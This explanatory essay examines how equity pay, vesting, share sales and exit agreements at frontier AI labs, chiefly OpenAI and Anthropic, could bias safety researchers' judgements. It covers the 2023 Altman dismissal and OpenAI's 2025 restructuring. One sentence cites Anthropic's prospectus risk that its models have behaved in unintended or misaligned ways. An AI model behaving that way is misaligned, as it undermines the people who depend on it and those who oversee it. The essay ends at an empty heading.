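# Pay, equity and the material interests of AI safety researchers

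## How frontier labs pay people, and how pay can bias a safety judgement

AI safety researchers try to make AI models safe and to find out whether they are. Many work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies sell the models that their safety researchers judge, and they pay the researchers partly in equity (company shares, or rights to shares or profits). A researcher who advises against releasing a model may therefore miss out on a rise in the value of their own equity if the company follows the advice.

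A risk evaluator is someone whose judgement can delay or stop the training or release of a model. Some safety researchers are risk evaluators, and executives, board members and outside testers can be too. They have a material interest in a decision if it could gain or lose them money, a job or a career. Other people then have reason to ask how large that interest is and which decision it favours, though the interest doesn't make a judgement wrong, just as an auditor's report isn't wrong because the audited company paid for it. The size and direction of the interest depend mostly on the details of pay contracts.

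### The parts of a pay package

A salary is a fixed amount of cash that doesn't depend on the company's share price. A bonus is extra cash, usually paid once a year, that depends on the employee's performance rating or the company's results. Equity is harder to value because nobody knows at signing what it will be worth. At frontier labs it can easily be worth more than the salary, and staff other than scientists get it too. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative post at $140,000 to $190,000 a year and described equity as "a major component of the total compensation", according to The Standard's *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

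A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants it. If that price is $10 and the share is now worth $50, the holder has a paper gain of $40. If the share falls to $8, the option is useless while the price stays there. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options as a hiring grant in 2024, with a fixed price of $1.30 a share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Standard reported that option holders across the company had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026. Holders need cash before they can turn a paper gain into money. In an example from SmartAsset, a website that matches savers with financial advisers, someone uses 10,000 options at $10 when the shares are worth $50. That person pays $100,000 for the shares and, with one of the two usual kinds of US option, owes income tax on a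 gain of $400,000 before selling anything.

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once stated conditions are met. The employee doesn't pay for the share, so an RSU keeps some value even after a steep fall in the price. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, most of Anthropic's RSUs carried two conditions before the company went public. Employees had to work there for four years to earn the full award. The paperwork for the listing also had to be approved, so someone could work there for years and still be waiting for the shares.

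For a long time, OpenAI used a third form, the profit participation unit (PPU), which is a claim on future profits. Sherwood News' *OpenAI isn't selling equity* attributes this to the company's structure, in which outside investors also bought a claim on profits and owned no shares. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that OpenAI dropped its profit caps when it restructured in October 2025, and that employees now hold regular equity.

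Employees come to own an equity grant gradually, often over four years, on a schedule called vesting, and they normally lose whatever has not vested when they leave. Many grants also have a cliff, a minimum period of employment before any equity vests, which is customarily twelve months. OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would abolish it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025).

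Even vested shares can be hard to sell while a company is private. Employees usually sell through a tender offer, an organised sale of some of their shares to investors or to the company. OpenAI bought back roughly $7 billion of shares from current and former employees in 2026, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. The company decides when a tender offer happens and who may join. For a 2025 buyback, Anthropic required two years of service and let each person sell at most 20% of their shares, up to $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

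A stock market listing makes it easier for employees to sell their shares, though rarely at once. A lock-up stops insiders from selling some or all of their shares for a period after the listing. Most lock-ups last 180 days, according to *Initial public offerings lockup agreements*, a US government guide for investors. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, chose a staggered lock-up. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and may sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results, The Standard reported.

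### One grant from offer letter to sale

Suppose a private lab hires a safety researcher, offering a salary and 48,000 options to buy shares at $10 each, the value of a share that day. The options vest over four years with a one-year cliff, so 12,000 vest after twelve months and then 1,000 vest each month. The table tracks the grant before tax, assuming the share price climbs to $100 and then slips.

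| Month | Share price | Event | Vested options held | Unvested options | Paper gain, vested | Paper gain, unvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | Researcher signs the offer letter | 0 | 48,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 11 | $20 | One month before the cliff | 0 | 48,000 | $0 | $480,000 |
| 12 | $20 | The cliff passes | 12,000 | 36,000 | $120,000 | $360,000 |
| 24 | $50 | Researcher sells 4,800 shares in a tender offer | 19,200 | 24,000 | $768,000 | $960,000 |
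| 36 | $80 | An ordinary working day | 31,200 | 12,000 | $2,184,000 | $840,000 |
| 50 | $100 | The lab lists; a 180-day lock-up begins | 43,200 | 0 | $3,888,000 | $0 |
| 56 | $90 | The lock-up ends and the researcher sells | 43,200 | 0 | $3,456,000 | $0 |

In the tender offer, the researcher pays $48,000 for 4,800 shares and sells them for $240,000. The $192,000 gain is the only money the researcher gets from the grant in more than four and a half years.

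The researcher's financial risk changes over time. In month 11, dismissal would wipe out the whole grant. By month 36, most of the gain is safe from dismissal, but $840,000 of it still depends on keeping the job. After the listing, nobody can take the options away, but the researcher cannot yet sell, and the fall from $100 to $90 during the six-month lock-up costs $432,000. A damaging report about the lab's newest model would be most unwelcome in that period. Few careers have such distinct stages, because companies often add new grants as old ones vest, and an employee who keeps receiving them always has unvested equity to lose.

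### Four ways in which pay can affect a safety judgement

Pay can bias a safety judgement most obviously through the share price. If a researcher reports that a model is dangerous and the lab delays it, revenue comes later, competitors gain ground and the researcher's holding loses value along with everyone else's. Options magnify the percentage loss. If a share is worth $50, an option to buy it at $10 carries a gain of $40, and a 5% fall in the share price removes $2.50, or about 6% of that gain. For a later recruit with options to buy at $80 when the share is worth $100, the same 5% fall removes a quarter of the gain.

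Owning shares can also make people more careful, because accidents hurt share prices. The first of 88 risk factors in Anthropic's IPO prospectus is that its models have behaved, and may again behave, in unintended or misaligned ways, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. If a release has a 10% chance of an accident that would halve the lab's value, the expected loss is 5% of that value, so a delay that costs 5% and removes the danger leaves shareholders no worse off. But shareholders lose money only from harm that lowers the share price. A share cannot fall below zero, however much damage a model does to people outside the company, and someone who sold before the accident loses nothing.

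Dismissal, by contrast, forfeits unvested equity whatever happens to the share price and whether or not the objection was sound. OpenAI's managers evidently think this affects behaviour. The company ended its vesting cliff so that new employees would feel free to take risks without worrying about losing their job before any equity vested, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). The change was aimed at new recruits in general, but telling a manager that a flagship model should wait is one such risk. Ending the cliff removes the fear of leaving with nothing, but it does little for someone in their second year, most of whose grant has yet to vest.

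Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their staff know one another, so a researcher whom colleagues regard as obstructive may get fewer offers elsewhere. The researcher may also miss out on promotions, computing time or new grants without losing the job. This pressure also affects people who own no equity, including outside evaluators who need a lab's cooperation to do their work.

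Finally, pay can bias people without their noticing. Safety decisions leave room for interpretation, such as whether a test result crosses a danger threshold, whether an alarming output was a fluke, or whether a safeguard is good enough. People tend to adopt beliefs that they profit from, so someone who will be richer if the model ships may ask for more proof of bad news than of good news, while sincerely believing that they are weighing both fairly. Firms also attract people who already hold such beliefs, since a person who thinks that building frontier models is reckless is unlikely to apply, and one who reaches that view after joining is likely to leave. Many members of safety teams join because they are worried, but those who stay have at least decided that working there is defensible. Paying them only in cash would do little about this selection. The selection also makes the effect of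 money hard to isolate, because well-paid safety staff who approve a release may have been swayed by their pay or may have taken the job because they already held such views.

### The size of the losses

An invented example helps to compare the share-price loss with the cost of dismissal. A researcher holds $4 million of equity, of which $2.5 million is unvested. The researcher is thinking of objecting to a release. The objection has a 10% chance of causing a delay, and the delay would cut the company's value by 5%. The expected loss on the equity is

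10% × 5% × $4 million = $20,000.

If the objection also carries a 10% chance of dismissal, the expected loss of unvested equity is

10% × $2.5 million = $250,000.

The fear of dismissal outweighs the fear of a lower share price by more than twelve to one. (Adding the two figures overstates the total by $1,250, since a dismissed researcher cannot also lose 5% of shares that are already gone.)

In general, the share-price loss is the chance of a delay, times the fall in value, times all the equity a person holds. The dismissal loss is the chance of dismissal times their unvested equity. Which loss is larger therefore depends on how much influence the person has and how much of their equity has vested, as three more hypothetical cases show.

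| Invented person | Equity | Unvested | Chance of delay | Fall in value | Chance of dismissal | Expected share-price loss | Expected dismissal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher above | $4m | $2.5m | 10% | 5% | 10% | $20,000 | $250,000 |
| New recruit with little influence | $1m | $1m | 1% | 5% | 10% | $500 | $100,000 |
| Early employee, nearly all vested | $20m | $1m | 10% | 5% | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
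| Head of safety who can stop a release | $50m | $5m | 50% | 10% | 5% | $2,500,000 | $250,000 |

If a delay and a dismissal are equally likely, a person's expected losses from the two are equal when the unvested fraction of their equity matches the fractional fall in the company's value. With a 5% fall, the share price becomes the larger worry only once more than 95% of their equity has vested. Most junior and mid-level staff are far from that point. The share price hardly matters to them, because they have little power to move it and a great deal to lose by being fired. The head of safety is in the opposite position, so a remedy that suits one may do little for the other. Faster vesting would protect a recruit but barely reduce the head of safety's exposure to the share price. Replacing shares with cash would remove that exposure, but the recruit would still have a lot to lose by being fired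 if the cash also arrived only after years of service.

The $250,000 figure probably overstates the researcher's expected loss, because unvested equity is pay for future work and a dismissed researcher can do other work. If another lab would offer a grant worth $1.5 million over the same years, the net loss falls to $1 million and the expected loss to $100,000, still five times the share-price figure. A reputation for trouble could prevent such an offer. The probabilities are also guesses, and the researcher's behaviour depends on their own estimate of the risk of dismissal, which one well-known dismissal could raise sharply.

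### Rewards for what is easy to count

Pay also influences what people work on, long before anyone raises an objection, by rewarding some kinds of work more than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the standard analysis, models a job with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured parts draw effort away from the rest, so the employer may do better to pay a flat wage with no performance reward.

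Their running example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but curiosity or creative thinking badly. A teacher who gets a bonus for test scores has reason to shift hours from creative thinking to test practice, even if the school values both.

Suppose that a worker can move effort freely between two tasks and finds an hour of either equally tiring. The worker will divide their time only if an extra hour pays the same on both. If the employer can measure only one of the tasks, an extra hour on the other pays nothing, so the worker will spend time on the unmeasured task only if extra work on the measured one pays nothing too. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a version of this for a building contractor whose work is worthless without attention to detail, which cannot be measured. The best contract is then a fixed fee with no bonus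 for finishing on time, even if the contractor does not mind financial risk. The proof assumes that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a reward and will divide it as the employer asks, which seems a fair description of many safety researchers.

The result weakens when doing one task makes the other easier. In the more general version, the best reward for the measured task depends on B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are what a little more measured and unmeasured work is worth to the employer, C₂₂ is the rate at which extra unmeasured work becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ is how much doing one task makes the other harder. C₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete for time, which shrinks the best reward, and negative when doing one makes the other easier, which raises it. Some safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, fits the second case because it makes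 the model both safer and easier to sell, but searching for reasons to postpone a launch does not fit it.

Safety work is hard to measure because success means that nothing goes wrong. If a model causes no disaster, the safety team may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. A researcher who looks for dangerous behaviour and finds none may have a safe model or a poor test, and the two look the same in a performance review. A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Some of the harms that worry researchers most would be rare or years away, long after the year's bonus has been paid. Other work in a lab is easier to measure. Mint reported that Anthropic told investors its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that revenue per employee had reached $6.6 million. These figures cover the whole company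 and do not show how Anthropic sets individual pay, but a lab has no comparable count of accidents avoided.

Equity has little effect on an employee's daily effort, because one person among thousands can hardly move the share price. The multitask problem is more likely to arise with promotions, bonuses and new equity grants, because they depend on what a manager can see. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting hard-to-measure tasks into separate jobs with weaker performance rewards. Frontier labs do place much of their safety work in separate teams, but they generally pay those teams in the same equity as everyone else.

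### Public benefit status and nonprofit control

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The rules for the best-known AI companies are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Anthropic is a PBC, and its stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Directors of a PBC have more freedom than directors of an ordinary company. In July 2026 a Delaware court held that PBC directors who sell control of their company are not bound by the usual duty to seek the best price for shareholders, as the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction*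 (2026) explains. Outsiders gain very little power, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. Under the Delaware Code, owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in striking the balance, unless it would in an ordinary company.

Nonprofit control lets an organisation with a charitable mission and no shareholders choose a company's directors, however many of the company's shares it owns. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group PBC after the restructuring of October 2025, yet it appoints every director, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. On safety and security questions those directors may consider only the mission, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt a release even where the company's risk thresholds would allow it.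 Delaware's attorney general secured both commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). However, the nonprofit is not alone in having the right to dismiss directors, as critics of the restructuring point out in Not For Private Gain's *November update*. The foundation also has money at stake, because its shares were worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring and it will receive more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

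Both arrangements place duties on directors and leave the researcher's contract unchanged. The value of the researcher's shares still depends on how the company does, and a dismissed researcher still loses unvested equity. A board with a safety duty might, however, change the odds of a delay or a dismissal. Suppose it doubled the chance that the invented researcher's objection leads to a delay, from 10% to 20%, and halved the chance of dismissal to 5%. The expected share-price loss would rise by $20,000 and the expected dismissal loss would fall by $125,000, so speaking up would cost $105,000 less on average. That depends on the board hearing about the objection, and managers, not directors, usually decide whether a researcher keeps the job.

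## OpenAI: nonprofit control and employees who own shares, 2019 to 2026

The nonprofit board that controls OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later, after almost all of the staff threatened to leave. Many of them held equity that would have been worth little if the company had collapsed. They held it under a structure that OpenAI had designed in 2019 to put its mission ahead of anyone's financial return.

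### A company with a ceiling on profits

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shares to give its staff. That year Altman, who then ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, emailed his co-founder Elon Musk and suggested paying the researchers partly in Y Combinator equity. Altman thought this would remove some of the conflict of interest, because the researchers' gains would not depend on what they built.

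In 2019 OpenAI moved most of its roughly 100 staff into a new company, OpenAI LP, to raise billions of dollars for computing power and offer recruits "startup-like equity" (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors and employees could earn only a limited return. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could become $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict.

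OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor, so it varied. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects the public evidence, cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would pass 600-fold within ten years.

The post does not explain how the cap worked for employees. OpenAI reportedly capped the value of their profit participation units (PPUs) at ten times the value at grant, so a recruit who received $2 million of PPUs could make at most $20 million. The table shows how the value of such a grant would have changed since early 2023, when investors valued OpenAI at about $29 billion. It assumes that the PPUs rose in proportion to the company's value. It also ignores dilution (the shrinking of each holder's share when a company issues new equity), so the real gains would be smaller.

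| Value of OpenAI | Grant with a tenfold cap | Grant without a cap |
|---|---|---|
| $29 billion (early 2023) | $2.0m | $2.0m |
| $86 billion (late 2023) | $5.9m | $5.9m |
| $290 billion | $20.0m | $20.0m |
| $500 billion (October 2025) | $20.0m | $34.5m |
| $852 billion (March 2026) | $20.0m | $58.8m |

A cap changes what an employee can lose from a safety decision. If OpenAI is worth $500 billion, its value has to fall by 42% before the capped grant loses any value, so a delay that lowers the company's value by 5% costs this employee nothing. But an employee whose grant has reached its cap has a strong reason to sell quickly, since further growth won't raise the grant's value and a crash could still wipe it out. OpenAI had no profits to share, so in practice employees got cash from their PPUs only when the company arranged a tender offer.

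### Five days in November 2023

The board then had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman. They gave the public little explanation beyond saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever had been weighing his concerns about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

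The three outsiders owned no equity in OpenAI, but Sutskever did. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that in May 2026 he put his stake at about $7 billion. That is about 0.8% of the company. The same fraction would have been worth about $700 million in November 2023, when he put his stake at risk by voting to dismiss Altman.

Other employees were about to sell some of their equity. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation at the start of the year. The dismissal put that sale in doubt.

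Over the weekend the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. OpenAI had said in 2019 that, to avoid a race, it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if its investors got nothing. The talks quickly failed. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion earlier in 2023 and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, and then offered jobs at the same pay to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them.

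In a letter to the board, employees threatened to accept Microsoft's job offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. Eventually 738 of about 770 employees (96%) signed, including Sutskever. Altman returned that Wednesday, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. The tender offer went ahead a few months later.

The board still had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but the directors gave way because they would have been left in charge of a company with hardly any staff. McCauley later testified that OpenAI had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. The 2019 rules kept most people with a financial stake off the board, but they gave the directors no way to stop employees from leaving together.

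### Why the staff signed

Some of the people involved have since explained their actions under oath in a lawsuit brought by Musk, who left the board in 2018. He sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The case went to trial in Oakland in April and May 2026.

Money is the most obvious explanation for the letter, but it gave each employee little reason to sign. Suppose an employee had PPUs worth $3 million and thought that Altman's return would cut the chance of a collapse from 60% to 10%, which made his return worth $1.5 million to that employee. One signature among hundreds would still hardly change the board's decision. An employee who cared only about money would therefore have hoped that colleagues signed, but would have gained very little by signing too.

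The pending tender offer can't explain all the signatures either. OpenAI had roughly doubled its headcount during 2023, and employees reportedly had to hold their PPUs for two years before selling. Since only about 32 people did not sign, hundreds of the signatories must have been too new to sell in the offer. They still had reason to care about their jobs and the value of their unvested equity.

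Peer pressure helps to explain why people signed even though a single signature mattered little. Senior managers, who had a say in everyone else's pay and promotion, were among the first to sign. As the list grew, a missing name became easier to notice. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". That is second-hand evidence from someone on the losing side, and it doesn't show how many employees felt pressured.

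Loyalty to Altman was not everyone's reason. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer at the time, testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and was sometimes deceptive with her and others (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Even so, she wanted him to stay because she thought OpenAI was in danger of falling apart. Sutskever, who had done more than anyone to remove Altman, told the court he had not wanted OpenAI to be destroyed.

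Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, testified that she signed because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, since Musk's lawyers had called her as a witness and she had left the company after it dissolved her team.

Fear of a collapse is the explanation best supported by these accounts, but they cannot rule out money as a motive. The witnesses testified two and a half years later, and few people would tell a jury that they had acted for the sake of their shares. A collapse would also have destroyed both the research and the equity, so staff had the same reason to sign whether they feared for the mission or for their savings. The staff's own threat to leave was a large part of why a collapse was likely.

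In the letter, the employees also complained that the directors had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". The directors' view was defensible, because the employees had all signed agreements that put the mission before their own stakes, and the directors were supposed to choose the mission if the two conflicted. Few of the staff seem to have expected anyone to act on those agreements.

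### The recapitalisation of October 2025

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would control the new corporation and also be a large shareholder in it (OpenAI, 2025).

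When the deal closed in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI. At the $500 billion valuation, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, and the combined stake of the employees and other investors was worth about $235 billion. All shareholders, including the employees who had held PPUs, now owned the same ordinary stock without a cap.

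Removing the caps moved money from the nonprofit to the other shareholders, at least if OpenAI does very well. The $2 million grant from early 2023, for example, could never have been worth more than $20 million under a tenfold cap, but as ordinary stock it was worth $34.5 million at the new valuation. Under the 2019 terms, the extra $14.5 million would have belonged to the nonprofit. Critics argued that the restructuring could send profits meant for charity to OpenAI's investors, founders and employees, as Fortune (2025) reported.

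At the trial, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in 2025 and in the 2023 Microsoft deal without properly assessing what it got in return. A lawyer for Microsoft replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether it lacked the money for any part of its mission. Schizer answered that it could have had more. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour and that he was assuming its version of the facts, so his evidence is weaker than an independent valuation would be. Still, the size of the stake doesn't show that the exchange was fair, because the nonprofit had given up its claim to everything above the caps, which could have been worth far more than $200 billion if OpenAI had grown enough.

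The jury sided with OpenAI after less than two hours. It decided the case on the company's argument that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether insiders had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

The recapitalisation also changed the nonprofit's material interest. Under the old terms, it would have collected its share only after investors and employees had reached their caps, which might never have happened. Now it holds shares, so its wealth rises and falls with their price. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, presented this as an advantage, because a more successful company gives the foundation more to spend on charity. But a safety delay that lowers the share price also leaves the foundation with less to give away.

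### What employees own and what they have sold

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set aside stock for employees worth about 10% of the company, or roughly $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets aside $50 billion for employee stock program*. It had already allocated them $80 billion of shares, or 16% of the company at a $500 billion valuation. The widely quoted employee stake of about 26% combines the two, so it overstates what employees owned at the time by including shares that OpenAI had reserved but not yet granted.

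The holdings are uneven. Brockman acknowledged at the trial that he had around $30 billion of shares, WIRED reported. Joshua Achiam, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for years, confirmed under cross-examination that his equity was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Musk's lawyers were trying to show the jury that this gave Achiam a reason to favour the company, and it would also give him a reason to favour a release.

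OpenAI's employees have had more chances to sell their shares than most employees of private companies. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate that the company completed at least eight share sales in the five years to June 2026, which brought employees more than $9 billion. In December 2024 the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from about 400 current and former employees at $210 a share, according to Fortune (2024), an average of up to $4 million each. Only people who had received their equity more than two years earlier could take part.

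The sales then grew. In October 2025 employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at the $500 billion valuation, and in 2026 OpenAI itself bought back the roughly $7 billion mentioned earlier, at $852 billion, as Mint reported. These sales affect a safety researcher's interests in two ways. Someone who has sold millions of dollars of stock can afford to lose the rest, and so can afford to object or resign. But OpenAI's control over the sales gives anyone still waiting to sell a reason to stay on good terms with it. (Until 2024 the company could also threaten to cancel the vested equity of people who left.)

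OpenAI's latest valuation is $1.25 trillion, though it has not finished raising money at that price. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it sought another $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but lowered both figures when demand fell short. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it had raised the first $11 billion by early November. At the start of December it was still trying to complete a round of up to $20 billion, according to *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (Exame, 2026).

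Employees will also have to wait for a stock market listing. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reported that in September Altman ruled out listing that year and said the company wanted to put safety and alignment first. In November, Brockman said he thought the company would be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (Reuters, 2026). The current target is the first half of 2027.

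### Whether legal form matters

Some critics of the AI industry argue that competition for capital makes every frontier developer maximise profit, whatever its legal form, and that a charter or nonprofit board survives only until it threatens large sums of money. Training frontier models costs billions of dollars, which only large technology companies and investors can supply. These funders have little reason to back a developer that might shelve a finished model for the public good when a rival would sell it. On this view, a developer that puts safety ahead of profit loses its funding and falls behind, and a less scrupulous one takes its place. Leaders who care about safety may even decide that pursuing profit is the responsible choice, because a lab that cannot keep up has no influence over how the technology develops.

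Much of OpenAI's history fits this argument. The company created the caps when it needed investors and removed them when it needed many more. The directors who dismissed Altman lost to an alliance of staff and Microsoft within a week. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers relied on the argument's first premise. They used depositions from McCauley and Murati to show that the company's leaders had thought massive outside investment necessary, The American Bazaar reported. In December 2026 Brockman told staff that revenue would be the company's most important business metric, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. In the same memo he asked them to resist commercial pressures that "get in the way of the mission", but did not specify which ones.

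The critics usually focus on investors and computing suppliers, but their argument also applies to OpenAI's employees, since the company cannot stay at the frontier without them and they own a large part of it. Competition for staff creates the same pressure as competition for capital, because a lab that capped its employees' gains today would be recruiting against rivals that offer uncapped stock.

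The best reply is that investors only need a good enough return, so a company can adopt some safeguards that reduce its value. If a safeguard lowers a company's expected value by 5%, investors can pay 5% less for their shares and still do as well as they would elsewhere. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI when returns were capped and a nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft. OpenAI's legal form also gave outsiders a say in 2025. Two attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI because charitable assets were involved, and the nonprofit kept control of the company as a result.

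Altman's decision to postpone the listing is weak evidence for the reply. A company that only wanted capital would presumably have listed as soon as it could, but OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had already favoured waiting until 2027, according to Mint. Investors' lukewarm response to the autumn funding round also suggests that 2026 would have been a poor time to sell shares.

The critics are right about the caps but go too far when they dismiss nonprofit control. A cap takes money from investors whenever a company does well enough to reach it, so they always have a reason to want it removed. A board's power to halt a release costs them almost nothing until the board uses it. Competition for capital should therefore remove the caps and leave the control in place, as happened in 2025. By the same reasoning, investors would probably fight hard if the board ever stopped an important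 model, and many employees might join them. None of those employees now has a cap on what they can gain from OpenAI's growth, as some did in 2023.

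## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity, 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose their vested equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. The promise was secret, and many employees learned of the requirement only when they resigned.

### What departing employees had to sign

Employees held their PPUs through a separate company called Aestas. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, which is a promise not to sue over anything that had happened so far. If they did not sign, all their units, including vested ones, fell to zero. The release had to be in a form acceptable to OpenAI, which gave OpenAI room to add other promises, although the clause did not mention criticism of the company.

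The release that OpenAI (2024) gave to people who resigned limited what they could say as well as their right to sue. Employees agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for true criticism, although it did not override rights that the law stops people from signing away. In return, employees kept their vested units and got nothing else.

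They also had to keep the terms secret for ever from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. Even telling a journalist "I have agreed not to criticise OpenAI" would have disclosed one of the terms, so outsiders could not tell a contented former employee from one who had promised not to criticise the company. If OpenAI could prove that someone had broken either promise, it could take back their equity and recover its legal costs.

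Departing employees had seven days to sign the release before it lapsed, even though the Aestas agreement allowed 60. The news site Vox reported that OpenAI refused to give one person an extra week and told another, who had asked for two, that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

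A court might have refused to enforce the promise. Each side of a contract normally has to give something, and OpenAI was offering employees equity they had already earned. OpenAI could have replied that, from the day it granted the equity, keeping it had depended on signing a release of legal claims. But agreeing in advance to give up lawsuits does not obviously mean agreeing to lifelong silence. An employee who wanted to settle the question would have had to risk their equity in private arbitration, and possibly pay OpenAI's legal fees if they lost.

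### The power to keep people out of share sales

One former employee refused to sign the first release and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed.

Exclusion from tender offers could hurt PPU holders almost as much as cancellation. They depended on these offers for cash, and the Aestas agreement included a warning that the company might never make a profit to share with them. They also needed the company's consent to transfer their units to anyone else. Under the same agreement, OpenAI chose the date, price and participants of each tender offer. An excluded person could have owned units worth millions on paper and had no way to turn them into cash before a stock market listing.

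The $6.6 billion share sale of October 2025 gives an idea of what exclusion from a sale could cost. About 75 of the more than 600 current and former employees who took part sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. The others sold roughly $8 million each on average.

OpenAI also disadvantaged former employees in less drastic ways. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that in at least two tender offers, OpenAI let current employees sell up to $10 million and former employees only $2 million. Former employees usually had to wait months longer to sell, and OpenAI excluded those who had joined a competitor. This exclusion was a particular problem for safety researchers, because competitors are among the few places where they can do similar work.

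OpenAI could also force a former employee to sell their units back at "fair market value". A seller paid that price would still have missed all later growth. Units worth $1 million when investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion would be worth nearly $10 million at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, ignoring dilution.

Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. The text of the Aestas agreement was somewhat narrower. It allowed cancellation if OpenAI removed a holder for reasons such as misconduct or a good-faith decision that keeping them as a member would be "materially adverse" to its interests. A company could easily apply the second reason to a persistent public critic.

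### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

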